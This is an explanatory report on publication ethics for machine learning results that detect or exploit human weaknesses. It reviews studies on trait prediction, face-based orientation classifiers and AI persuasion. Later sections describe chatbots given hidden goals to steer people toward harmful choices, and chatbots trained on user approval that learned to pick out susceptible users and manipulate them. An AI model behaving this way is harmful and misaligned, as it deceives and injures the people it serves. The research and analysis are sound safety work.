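# Publishing machine learning results that expose exploitable human vulnerabilities

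## The question and the terms it needs

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers have found that a model can identify users who have a psychological weakness, or exploit such a weakness to change what people believe, buy or do. A result like this can help clinicians and regulators guard against harm, but it can also help a company or a fraudster cause it. Researchers have no settled rule for how much of such a result to publish, if any, or whom to tell first.

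The example used throughout is an invented study of conversations between a chatbot and people who have given up gambling. The research team finds that the chatbot can identify from twenty messages which users are likely to relapse. The team also finds which wording brings them back to betting. The first finding is a detection result, which shows that a model can identify who has a given trait or weakness. The second is an exploitation result, which shows that a model can use a weakness to change what people do.

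The case is realistic. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field*, a plan for a review of research on that subject, describes a study by Auer and Griffiths, who matched online casino players' account records with the players' own reports of gambling problems. Given one player with problems and one without, their better model would rank the player with problems higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The plan also describes studies that predicted later high-risk gambling from a customer's first seven days.

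### What there is to publish

The team could make at least six things public:

- the bare finding that a chatbot can do this;
- the size of the effect, meaning how often the prediction is right and how many more people go back to gambling after reading the wording;
- the wording itself;
- the prompts, which are the written instructions that led the chatbot to make the prediction or compose the wording;
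- the data, here the users' messages and a record of who relapsed;
- the trained model, a file that does the predicting for whoever runs it.

In this report, an artefact is anything a team releases besides the written finding: prompts, code, data, a trained model or a finished tool. The Partnership on AI, which brings companies and researchers together on such questions, advises authors to decide separately whether to release each component, since a team can often share an insight and withhold the model that embodies it.

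*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) ranks possible releases in eight grades of availability, from a mere idea through a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, trained models and source code to a ready-made product. The scale is based on the idea that the fewer details a team shares, the more skill an outsider needs to reproduce the work. This is true of the team's predictor but much less true of the wording, which anyone can paste into an email. A few sentences quoted in a paper might do more damage than the code, even though they would look harmless on a list of technical releases.

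### How a model learns to predict and to write

Most current models are neural networks, layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that these strengths are the model's weights, and that training adjusts them whenever the model makes a mistake. The model ends up applying a rule that nobody wrote and that is stored in the weights as a very long list of numbers.

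To train a predictive model, researchers need examples labelled with the right answers. In *Automatic detection of problem-gambling signs from online texts using large language models*, Smith, Reiter and Peters (2023) labelled 504 posts from a German gambling forum by hand, using the diagnostic criteria for gambling disorder and a questionnaire on mistaken beliefs about gambling. They found signs of problem gambling in 138 posts. They then took a language model that had already learned general German from sources such as Wikipedia and news articles, and fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on the labelled posts.

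How well it worked depends on which error matters more. The version with the best overall score caught 91% of the problem posts, but about four in ten of the posts it flagged were false alarms. Another version was right for 95% of the posts it flagged but missed about four in ten of the problem posts. Smith and colleagues judged single posts, not people, and did not try to predict relapse. The invented team has gone further by judging people and trying to predict relapse.

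A chatbot is built the same way but for a different task. Developers first train it to continue text, using an enormous number of examples, and then refine it, partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer. A user then steers it with a prompt, and a new prompt can produce quite different behaviour without changing the weights.

The team's artefacts therefore differ in how easily outsiders can reuse them. An outsider can try a published prompt on any other chatbot within minutes, though it may not work there. Weights are more reliable. If a developer releases them for download (an "open-weight" release), anyone with suitable hardware can run the model beyond the developer's control, whereas a closed model stays on its owner's servers. Data can be nearly as useful as weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models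 on as few as 1,000 examples generated by stronger ones, and Smith and colleagues used only a few hundred posts. If the team withheld its model but released its labelled messages, outsiders might still be able to build a similar model.

### Why the field publishes openly and fast

A publication norm is a shared expectation about what researchers make public, to whom and when. In machine learning, the norm is to publish nearly everything immediately. Researchers usually post a paper as a preprint, a version that is free to read before peer review, and most use the repository arXiv. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026), in *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable*, report that arXiv holds more than three million submissions, with computer science adding the largest share each month.

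Researchers increasingly publish artefacts such as code and data with their papers. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, examined 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. Over the same years, the conferences' yearly output grew from 1,206 papers to 12,026. The conferences now have checklists that cover such artefacts, but the rise in openness began before the first checklist was introduced in 2019, so it seems to reflect the field's habits more than its rules.

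Researchers have good reasons to publish openly. Other people can check a result only if they can rerun it. In an earlier replication study that Coakley and colleagues rely on, 6 of 7 papers with code and data held up, compared with 5 of 15 with data alone. The samples are small, but the difference is in the expected direction. The Partnership on AI adds that openness spreads the benefits of research beyond private firms and lets others work on countermeasures. It also describes how a team could decide that releasing its training data would be irresponsible, then have its paper rejected by a conference that requires public data.

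There are exceptions. Smith and colleagues, for example, did not post their forum data, which they had no right to share, and offered the code on request for scientific purposes.

Authors who post a paper to arXiv grant it an irrevocable licence to distribute their work, and arXiv keeps old versions when it adds new ones. Pennekamp and colleagues call this "effective immutability". arXiv also publishes the source files used to typeset most papers, including the authors' comments to one another, and many authors don't know this. Pennekamp and colleagues discuss a study of 600,000 submissions, which found that 27% of the uploaded data was not needed to produce the papers. If the gambling team cut the harmful wording from its paper but left it in a hidden comment in the source file, it would still have published the wording, with no practical way to take it back.

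### What counts as an exploitable human vulnerability

An exploitable human vulnerability is a recurring feature of how people think, feel or decide that someone else can use to move them against their own interest. A model can learn the feature because it recurs, either across many people or in one person on many occasions. Many gamblers, for example, believe that a run of wins will continue. The feature may also be peculiar to one person. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which sets out a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots, treats influence tailored to an individual as more troubling than influence that plays on a general susceptibility.

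The person may be aware of what is happening. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, an explanatory paragraph of the EU's AI Act, covers techniques that people notice and still cannot resist, an experience familiar to many gamblers.

The phrase "against their own interest" is hard to apply, because the gambler does click on the offer. An English case shows that a person's consent can be a poor guide to their interest. Between 2017 and 2019, the firm behind Sky Betting and Gaming processed the data of a problem gambler, known as RTM, and sent him targeted marketing. He sued, arguing that this had made him gamble and lose more. A High Court judge held that his condition had impaired his consent too much for it to count. In *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the Court of Appeal set that ruling aside and sent the case back. It held that the test of consent is objective. A firm must prove that the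 customer clearly indicated agreement and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the particular customer's vulnerability is not relevant to the test.

The judges interpreted data protection law and did not decide whether the marketing was good for RTM. A person can validly consent to a message that works against his interests. What he tries to do when the urge is weaker is a better guide to those interests than his consent, and repeated failed attempts to stop were among the most common themes in the problem posts that Smith and colleagues read.

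A software flaw is a departure from what a program's makers intended, and they can usually correct it. Human vulnerabilities are different because people have no specification and no maintainer. The Partnership on AI encountered this problem with realistic fake video, where the weakness is "a feature of the human visual system" and it is unclear whom a researcher should notify.

An exploitable vulnerability is also different from ordinary persuadability. People change their minds for many reasons, often sound ones. Persuasion can work through reasons that a person consciously weighs, while manipulation often bypasses that weighing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws a similar distinction.

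Exploitable vulnerabilities are most likely to be confused with the "vulnerable groups" of research ethics and child protection, which are minors, older adults and people with psychiatric diagnoses. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that lists of such groups work badly as the only trigger for protection. No list is ever complete, and the categories overlap, so a grieving 78-year-old man with heart failure who lives alone falls under several rules at once. Lists also treat vulnerability as permanent, when it may begin with a divorce and end within months. They follow the philosopher Florencia Luna, who describes layers of vulnerability that circumstances add and remove, and conclude that vulnerability is a relation between a person, a situation and a form of exposure. They still see a use for groups, because the main risk to children may never show in a conversation.

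The gambling case supports them. The users the chatbot picks out may be well-paid forty-year-olds who appear on no list of vulnerable groups. The AI Act would not obviously cover them either. Its Article 5(1)(b), quoted on the Oxford University Press blog (2024), bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation to distort people's behaviour. A lawyer would have to argue that a gambling disorder is a disability. The article also bans only selling or using such a system, and does not address what a researcher may publish about one.

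One hard case for the definition is trust in a familiar voice. This trust is reasonable, since a caller who sounds like your daughter nearly always is your daughter, but a fraudster with a cloned voice can use it to empty a bank account. Under the definition it is an exploitable vulnerability, even though it is not a defect and nobody would be better off without it. The term describes what someone else can do with a trait and implies no judgement of the person who has it.

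Responding to good evidence is not an exploitable vulnerability, even though it is regular and other people can make use of it. Someone who shows a gambler an accurate table of the odds can move him only where accurate odds lead. To move him elsewhere, they would have to fake the table, or tell him a true story about a jackpot winner and leave out everyone who lost. They would then be exploiting his failure to check a source, or the weight he gives to a vivid case, rather than his response to good evidence.

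This gives a rough test for a vulnerability, which is whether the influence would work just as well if the facts pointed the other way. The cloned voice and the jackpot story would, but the honest table of odds would not, so responsiveness to good evidence is not a vulnerability. Many things still meet the test, including most kinds of trust, so calling something an exploitable vulnerability is not enough to justify secrecy. Everybody already knows that people trust voices, for example. The case for secrecy depends on how much a particular finding adds to what a would-be exploiter can already do.

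### Information hazards and dual use

The danger in publishing is usually called an information hazard, a term that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk arising from the actual or potential spread of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes falsehoods, so if the gambling team's result were a statistical fluke, publishing it might still do damage, but it would not be an information hazard.

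Several of Bostrom's types fit the case. The effective wording is a data hazard, because the specific content is dangerous. The news that a chatbot can spot a coming relapse is an idea hazard, because a capable developer who knows that something is possible can often work out how to do it. Even if the components are already public, a much-discussed paper may create an attention hazard by drawing the attention of people with bad intentions to them. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression can have the same effect, since secrecy suggests that the information is valuable. He catalogued harms without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, so calling a result an information hazard does not settle whether it should be published.

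The benefits may come from the same result. Research is dual-use when people can use it for harm as well as good, and Hagendorff traces the problem to the gap between what an application's makers intend and what its users intend. *Identifying Predictors of Gambling Episodes and Craving Using Ecological Momentary Assessment* is the plan for a study in which 109 at-risk gamblers wore smartwatches and answered short surveys three times a day for 28 days. Its purpose is to find out what precedes a gambling episode, so that help can arrive at the right moment. A bookmaker with no malice who wanted to sell more bets would also find it useful to know that moment.

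Researchers who face such a choice have three existing practices to draw on. In coordinated disclosure, which comes from computer security, the person who finds a flaw reports it to those who can fix it, then tells the public after an agreed delay. In staged release, which some language model developers have used, a developer releases a model in steps and watches for misuse between them. In ethics review, a committee must approve research on people before it starts. None of these practices was designed for vulnerabilities in the general public, where no vendor can issue a patch and the people at risk may never have taken part in the study.

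## Studies in which models detect a weakness

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into groups, such as people who will relapse and people who will not. It learns from labelled examples which traces of behaviour go with a hidden trait. It can then guess whether anyone else who leaves similar traces has that trait, even if they have never told anyone about it.

### From Facebook likes to private traits

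In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel predicted personal traits from data as ordinary as Facebook Likes, which were public by default at the time. Their 58,466 participants were American volunteers who had given a Facebook app called myPersonality their profiles, test scores and lists of Likes.

The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things a person might like, with a 1 for every Like and a 0 everywhere else. They then compressed the columns into 100 composite scores, each capturing a pattern of Likes that tend to occur together. For sexual orientation, drug use and parents' separation, they used 30 scores because they had fewer answers to learn from. They then fitted a regression, a formula that gives each score a weight so that the weighted sum comes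 as close as possible to the known answers. They tested the formula only on people whose answers they had not used to fit it.

The model picked the gay man out of a gay–straight pair 88% of the time. This is the measure that Auer and Griffiths used for problem gamblers, and it doesn't mean that the model was right about 88% of men. On the same measure, the model scored 75% for sexual orientation in women, 85% for telling Democrats from Republicans, between 65% and 73% for relationship status and the use of cigarettes, alcohol or drugs, and 60% for whether someone's parents had separated before that person turned 21.

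The model did less well on the traits closest to a psychological weakness. Its predictions of emotional stability and satisfaction with life had correlations of 0.30 or lower with people's questionnaire scores, where 1 is a perfect match. Openness to experience was the exception among the personality traits, with a correlation of 0.43, not far below the 0.50 correlation between the same people's scores when they take the questionnaire twice.

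Few of the useful Facebook Likes revealed a trait on their own. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weak evidence from Likes of popular pages, such as Britney Spears's. Liking the page for curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, for no obvious reason. Users therefore can't keep a trait private just by avoiding pages about it.

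Kosinski and colleagues withheld very little. They published a table of the most predictive Likes, deposited their data in the myPersonality project's database and pointed readers to a website that demonstrated the personality predictions. They also warned that such predictions, even incorrect ones, could threaten a person's "well-being, freedom, or even life". Yet they suggested that insurers could use the predictions in advertisements, stressing security to neurotic people and threats to emotionally stable ones. The paper appeared five years before the Cambridge Analytica scandal made psychological targeting with Facebook data notorious.

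### Depression in posts and messages

Depression is a more obvious vulnerability than openness, and it can also be detected from social media posts. In *Predicting Depression via Social Media*, De Choudhury and colleagues (2013) recruited Twitter users who completed a standard depression questionnaire and reported when their depression had begun. They then examined these users' posts from the year before it began. Their classifier for predicting depression was right in about 70% of cases. The signs included less social activity, more negative emotion and more talk of relationships and medicines.

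*Facebook Language Predicts Depression in Medical Records* (Eichstaedt et al., 2018) had better evidence of who was depressed because it compared posts with diagnoses. Of 683 emergency department patients who shared their Facebook history and medical records, 114 had a diagnosis of depression. A model that used only posts from before the first recorded diagnosis ranked a depressed patient above one without the diagnosis 69% of the time, about as well as common screening questionnaires do. It had some predictive power up to three months before the diagnosis. The linked posts and records were protected health information, so the researchers could share only group averages of the language they measured.

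A three-month lead is valuable to a doctor, but also to a lender or a casino, which could act on a person's condition before the person knows what it is.

Both teams needed training data from people whose answers were already known, which used to be hard to get without access to a clinic or a popular app. Large language models have made this less of an obstacle. Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Facebook posts of 1,000 people and asked for personality scores, without training the models for the task. The scores had a modest average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own questionnaire answers, but newer models have since replaced both GPT models, and an outsider could repeat the exercise with a prompt and a chatbot subscription. Withholding a trained classifier protects fewer people when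 a general-purpose model can do some of the same work.

### Sexual orientation from photographs

The best-known dispute over publishing a detection result concerns sexual orientation. Being gay is not a weakness, but it becomes dangerous when other people are hostile. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, counted at least eight countries where homosexuality or homosexual acts carried the death penalty.

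In September 2017, *The Economist* reported that two Stanford researchers, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, had trained a model to tell gay from straight people by their faces. Their paper appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* the following year. According to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, they started with 130,741 public photos from an American dating website and kept 35,326 photos of 14,776 people. All of the people were white, and about half were looking for a same-sex partner.

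Wang and Kosinski used VGG-Face, an existing neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities and that turns any face into a list of 4,096 numbers. They compressed the list and fitted a regression to it, much as Kosinski had done with Likes. From one photo of each person, the model picked the gay man out of a gay–straight pair 81% of the time, and the gay woman 71% of the time. With five photos of each person, its accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women. Human judges who saw the same kind of photo were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

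In *Author Note*, a defence of the study last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang write that they spent much time considering whether to publish the results because they "did not want to enable the very risks" they were warning about. They decided to publish partly because companies and governments already knew that faces reveal intimate traits, as patents showed, so silence would keep only the public and lawmakers uninformed. They also argue that the study gave would-be snoopers no advantage because it used off-the-shelf tools, public data and standard methods.

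These reasons conflict a little. If the method was so standard that publication taught snoopers nothing, the danger lay mainly in the publicity, which the authors wanted. Leuner reports a similar objection from the psychologist Alexander Todorov, who argued that merely discussing the possibility might encourage repressive governments to try it.

A warning is also worth more when someone can act on it. Kosinski and Wang say that Facebook stopped showing Likes publicly within weeks of the 2013 paper. Nobody can hide people's faces by changing a default setting, and Kosinski and Wang doubt that many people would cover theirs. They conclude that gay people's safety will depend more on tolerance and human rights than on privacy. They may well be right, but then the warning could do little in the short run for a gay man in a hostile country.

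Wang and Kosinski did not name the dating site. The blog post *Amateurs, dilettantes, hacks, cowboys, clones* (2017) reports that Kosinski told *The Economist* the omission was intentional, and describes it as perhaps the paper's biggest fault. Wang and Kosinski later posted their analysis code and anonymised data, with permission from Stanford's review board.

Two American LGBTQ organisations, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, immediately condemned the study. Towle (2017), in *GLAAD and HRC Denounce Study*, reproduces their statement, which called the work "junk science" and asked readers to imagine a brutal regime using it to find and persecute people. The organisations were wrong about peer review, which the journal had already carried out. They had a stronger complaint about consultation. According to PinkNews' *Artificial Intelligence that can tell if you’re gay is ‘dangerous and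 flawed’* (2017), they said they had raised their concerns with the researchers months earlier and received no follow-up.

### What the model was reading

Kosinski and Wang believed that the model had found real differences in the shape of faces. They reported that, on average, the gay men had narrower jaws and longer noses, and the lesbians had larger jaws. This would fit a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. They accepted that grooming differed too.

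In the most detailed reply, *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Google researchers Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, with Todorov, asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their looks and habits. Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often than straight people, straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians, and young straight men were more likely to have beards than young gay men. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, a rule based on eyeshadow alone correctly identified which was which 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, including ones about hair length and working outdoors, raised this to 70%, almost the same as the 71% that the neural network achieved from one photo.

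They also suggested that camera angle could explain the differences in face shape. A selfie taken from below enlarges the chin and shortens the nose, so if straight men tend to hold the camera lower, they will seem to have differently shaped faces.

Leuner tested these ideas in a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, using 20,910 new photos from dating sites with no restriction by race or country. Leuner rebuilt the two main models and trained another on photos blurred until only 25 coloured squares remained. The table shows how often each method correctly identified the gay person in a gay–straight pair, using one photo of each person.

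| Method | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges (Wang and Kosinski) | 61% | 54% |
| Neural network (Wang and Kosinski) | 81% | 71% |
| Neural network (Leuner) | 68% | 77% |
| Face shape only (Leuner) | 62% | 72% |
| 25 coloured squares (Leuner) | 63% | 72% |
| Seven survey questions, no photo (Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) | not reported | 70% |

Leuner's study replicated the main finding, that a model can learn to separate these photos, but gave much less support to the explanation from face shape. The 25 squares show no jaw or nose, yet a model predicted as well from them as from measurements of the face. The outline of the face, which had been among the best clues in the original study, was among the poorest in Leuner's.

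There was little support for the theory about selfie angles either. Leuner found only weak links between sexual orientation and the angle of the head. The models' predictions also stayed the same across photos in which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had changed their own glasses, make-up, facial hair and camera angle, though a test of three people is limited evidence.

The sources of the photos may be a bigger problem. The first dating site Leuner used had too few gay users, so two other sites, one for gay men and one for gay women, supplied more than nine in ten of the gay photos collected, by Leuner's count. Every straight photo came from the first site. A model could score well partly by learning how the sites differ, for instance in image quality or in the countries their users come from. To protect the people in the photos, Leuner did not name the sites and kept all individual data private,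 so outsiders cannot check how much of the result comes from differences between the sites.

Later work also suggests that the signal comes more from the photo than from the face. In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), Dawei Wang, who is not the Wang of the 2018 study, covered up more and more of each dating photo until only a thin border of background was left. A model could still predict sexual orientation better than chance from the border, or from just three numbers for the brightness of the red, green and blue in a photo. Wang concludes that people can't protect themselves by masking or blurring their pictures, and that companies and governments should be responsible for protecting them.

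Wang and Kosinski reply that the threat to privacy is much the same even if the model relies on grooming, because people make many grooming choices unconsciously. This is a good answer for openly gay people, but they have the least to lose from detection. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) point out in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* that the gay people on the dating site wanted others to know they were gay. A man who hides his orientation may avoid the signals the model learned, so the model could miss him and flag a straight man who likes glasses and bright photos. The test on Facebook pictures does not remove this doubt, because Wang and Kosinski chose men who had liked pages such as "I love being gay".

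Even the original figures are now in some doubt. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, Gelman published a reanalysis by anonymous critics who shuffled the records in the released data and repeated the procedure. They got no result above 57%. Gelman had not checked their work. To keep people anonymous, the original researchers had removed some variables and added random noise before releasing the data, and they noted in their code that results might differ slightly. The drop from 81% is larger than that, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the original analysis, the released files or the reanalysis is at fault.

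### Why most of the people flagged may not have the trait

All of these percentages come from comparing pairs or from samples that were about half gay. Most hidden traits are much rarer in real life, so a larger share of the people a model flags would not have the trait.

If 5% of a group of 1,000 people have some trait, 50 people have it and 950 do not. A test that is right 90% of the time for both groups would correctly flag 45 of the 50 and wrongly flag 95 of the 950.

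| | Has the trait | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

So 45 of the 140 people flagged have the trait, or about 32%. The general rule, where *p* is the share of people with the trait, *a* the test's accuracy for them and *b* its accuracy for everyone else, is:

share of flags that are right = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*))

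Gelman and colleagues do the same calculation for sexual orientation. If 4% of people are gay and the test is 90% accurate for both gay and straight people, only 27% of those it flags are gay. Even a test that identified every gay person would have to classify nearly 96% of straight people correctly for half of those it flagged to be gay.

The user of a test can reduce false positives by flagging only the people with the highest scores. Kosinski and Wang give an example with 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a model as accurate as theirs is when given five photos of each man. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay, as are nine of the top ten. A police force that wanted only a few arrests could use the list of ten, though it would miss most of the gay men.

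People can be harmed whether they are flagged correctly or wrongly. Suppose the trait is homosexuality and the list reaches a hostile government. The 45 people who are gay lose a secret that may have kept them safe, and the 95 who aren't face interrogation too. Those 95 may find it hard to clear themselves, because no document proves that a person is straight. If the trait is depression and the list goes to employers, the 45 may lose their jobs because they are ill, and the 95 because the model misclassified them.

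A detector that is far too inaccurate for diagnosis can still be accurate enough for exploitation, because the errors matter more for some uses than for others. A doctor could ask all 140 people further questions, which would do little harm to the 95 who are well, although the five people the test missed would get no help. Someone selling a bad loan to depressed people has even less reason to care about the errors, because sending 140 messages costs almost nothing and about one in three would reach a depressed person, compared with one in twenty without the detector.

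Nearly all the people at risk are outside the study. The 58,466 myPersonality volunteers in the study agreed to share their data, but Kosinski and colleagues note that others could apply the method to large numbers of people without their consent or knowledge. The study can therefore expose millions of people individually. Hagendorff distinguishes applications that target individuals in this way, such as "gaydar", from those that threaten a whole society.

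A detector can be dangerous even if it doesn't work. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a paper in which two computer scientists in China said their program could identify "criminals" from identity photos with nearly 90% accuracy. They also describe start-ups that offered to read character from faces. If police stop an innocent man because of such a program, he is harmed even though the program is nonsense.

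This is why GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign could call the same study both junk and dangerous without contradicting themselves. It also gives researchers a reason to publish a detector's weaknesses as prominently as its successes. An official who reads "91% accurate" may trust the list, and learning that 53 of the 100 men on it are straight would give that official some reason to doubt it.

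## Studies in which models exploit a weakness

Someone can use a detection result to decide whom to approach, but not what to say to them. To show that a model can also exploit a weakness, researchers need to run an experiment that compares people the model tries to influence with others.

### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

Much influence is harmless, so researchers have to define the kind they are studying. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence meant to change a person's belief or behaviour, and treats manipulation as a harmful form of it. A rational persuader is open about their goal and offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. A manipulator deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's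 ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind also separate two kinds of harm. Manipulation always does process harm, because it fails to respect the person's right to think a decision through. It does outcome harm only if it works and the resulting change is bad for the person. Suppose the gambling team's chatbot tells a man who has given up betting that his luck is about to turn. The chatbot does only process harm if he closes the window, but it also does outcome harm if he places a bet and loses his rent money.

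The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to, so its focus is mainly on outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues also measure the process, partly because a developer testing a model before release can observe how it behaves but not what will later happen to its users.

The two categories leave out accurate messages that exploit a weakness through their timing. For example, a chatbot might truthfully tell the same man, just as a craving starts, that the betting shop on his street is open until ten. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately leave aside when rational persuasion can do harm, and a team with a result like this could not decide whether to publish it by checking that the messages were true.

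### Persuasion by facts, true and false

The distinction is harder to draw in a study of political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told each model which side to take and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or appealing to the person's moral values. They measured the effect against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

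The most persuasive strategy was an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which has caused widespread worry, added less than half a point on average. Among the participants who were followed up a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained.

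When instructed to use facts, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Because many of the claims were wrong and few participants can have had time to check them all, this only partly resembles rational persuasion.

The errors themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, its persuasiveness did not increase, but this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, across all conditions, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims were more persuasive than accurate ones.

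If so, participants were responding more to the number of claims than to whether they were true. This is an exploitable vulnerability by the rough test from the first section, which is whether the influence would work just as well if the facts supported the opposite conclusion. It is less clearly manipulation as Akbulut and colleagues define it, because manipulation has to be deliberate and nobody had asked for false claims except in one test.

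Hackenburg and colleagues published their code and replication materials, and their supplement contains the full text of the strategies. Withholding the most effective strategy would have achieved little, since it amounts to asking for a lot of facts.

### How a model comes to exploit people

A model may exploit people because someone trained it or told it to. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) shows how this can work without words. The researchers first recorded people playing simple games and trained a neural network to imitate their choices. They then trained a second network, the adversary, against this imitation, rewarding the adversary whenever the imitation did what they wanted. Finally, they used the adversary on real players.

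In one game, players repeatedly chose between two options, and the adversary decided in advance which choices would win. It had to give both options the same number of winning turns, so neither was better overall. Players still chose the option the adversary favoured about 70% of the time. The adversary had learned to mislead players without showing them false results, by using up the other option's wins on turns when they were unlikely to pick it.

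Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the predictor picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about six points to nine, matching a much larger commercial model from 2024. Someone with a modest budget could therefore build a strong persuader outside the control of any AI company.

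A model may also learn to exploit people without anyone intending it. Developers often train chatbots on users' approval, such as a thumbs-up after a reply. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, some of whom gave high ratings to replies that harmed them. The chatbots learned to give such replies, and one encouraged a simulated former drug user to take a dose.

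The chatbots learned this even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible. They recognised those users from signs they gave and behaved normally with everyone else. The training rewards this behaviour because most users prefer ordinary help and only a few give higher ratings for something worse. The model ends up both detecting the weakness and exploiting it, as the gambling team did, although nobody has asked it to do either.

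A developer could easily miss the problem. If 2% of users are susceptible and a company tries the chatbot on 50 people chosen at random, the chance that none of them is susceptible is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The study used simulated users, so it does not show how often this happens in real products. It still gives a reason to publish, because a developer who doesn't know that a chatbot can become manipulative by accident may release one that does, and a fraudster gains little from learning it. Williams and colleagues put their code online.

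### A hidden goal in the prompt

Writing a prompt is much easier than training a model. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested what a prompt alone can do in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), a trial with 233 Chinese and English speakers. Each participant worked through three imaginary problems. Some participants had to buy things, such as a fitness tracker, and others had to handle emotional difficulties, such as a quarrel with a close friend.

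Each problem came with one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that did not exist, or a cheap one with an expensive subscription. A harmful way to handle a quarrel might be to take all the blame. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. One version tried to help. Another had a hidden goal of steering participants towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as flattery and false urgency. The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option.

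| Type of problem | Neutral chatbot | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the paper's results section and match its detailed statistics. The abstract gives different financial figures for the neutral chatbot (35.8%) and the one with only a hidden goal (62.3%). The results also count people who moved from one harmful option to another, and so overstate how many participants gave up a good choice.

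The list of tactics seems to have added nothing, but only 38 people used each of the manipulative chatbots in the financial problems, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The simpler chatbot also had more than a hidden goal. Its prompt set out a points system for success, supplied the participant's personality scores and told it to consider the weaknesses that go with them. The trial therefore suggests that a manipulator can do without a list of tactics, but not that a hidden goal alone is enough.

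Participants rarely noticed the manipulation, and most found even the manipulative chatbots helpful. In the financial problems, 29% of those who used the chatbot with a list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who used the one with only a hidden goal. A list of tactics may make a manipulative chatbot easier to spot, but the groups were too small to be sure of the difference.

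Sabour and colleagues printed the prompts for all three chatbots. They accepted that this might help malicious people build better manipulators, but decided that other researchers needed the prompts to check and repeat the work. They also argued that the main danger lies in the hidden goal, because the more sophisticated prompt had done little extra harm. They share their data and code only with people who ask, give a clear justification and sign a data use agreement.

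### A larger trial in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read cards that argued for one side. The rest discussed the subject for at least five exchanges with the model, which had a covert goal of winning them over to one side.

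The researchers ran two versions of the model. They told one to use particular manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They told the other not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone, and did not mention manipulation.

The researchers also asked participants to act on their opinions, for example by signing a petition, asking to see a financial adviser, or giving up part of their bonus payment to fund a campaign group or try a supplement. The campaign groups, investment funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers explained the set-up to participants afterwards.

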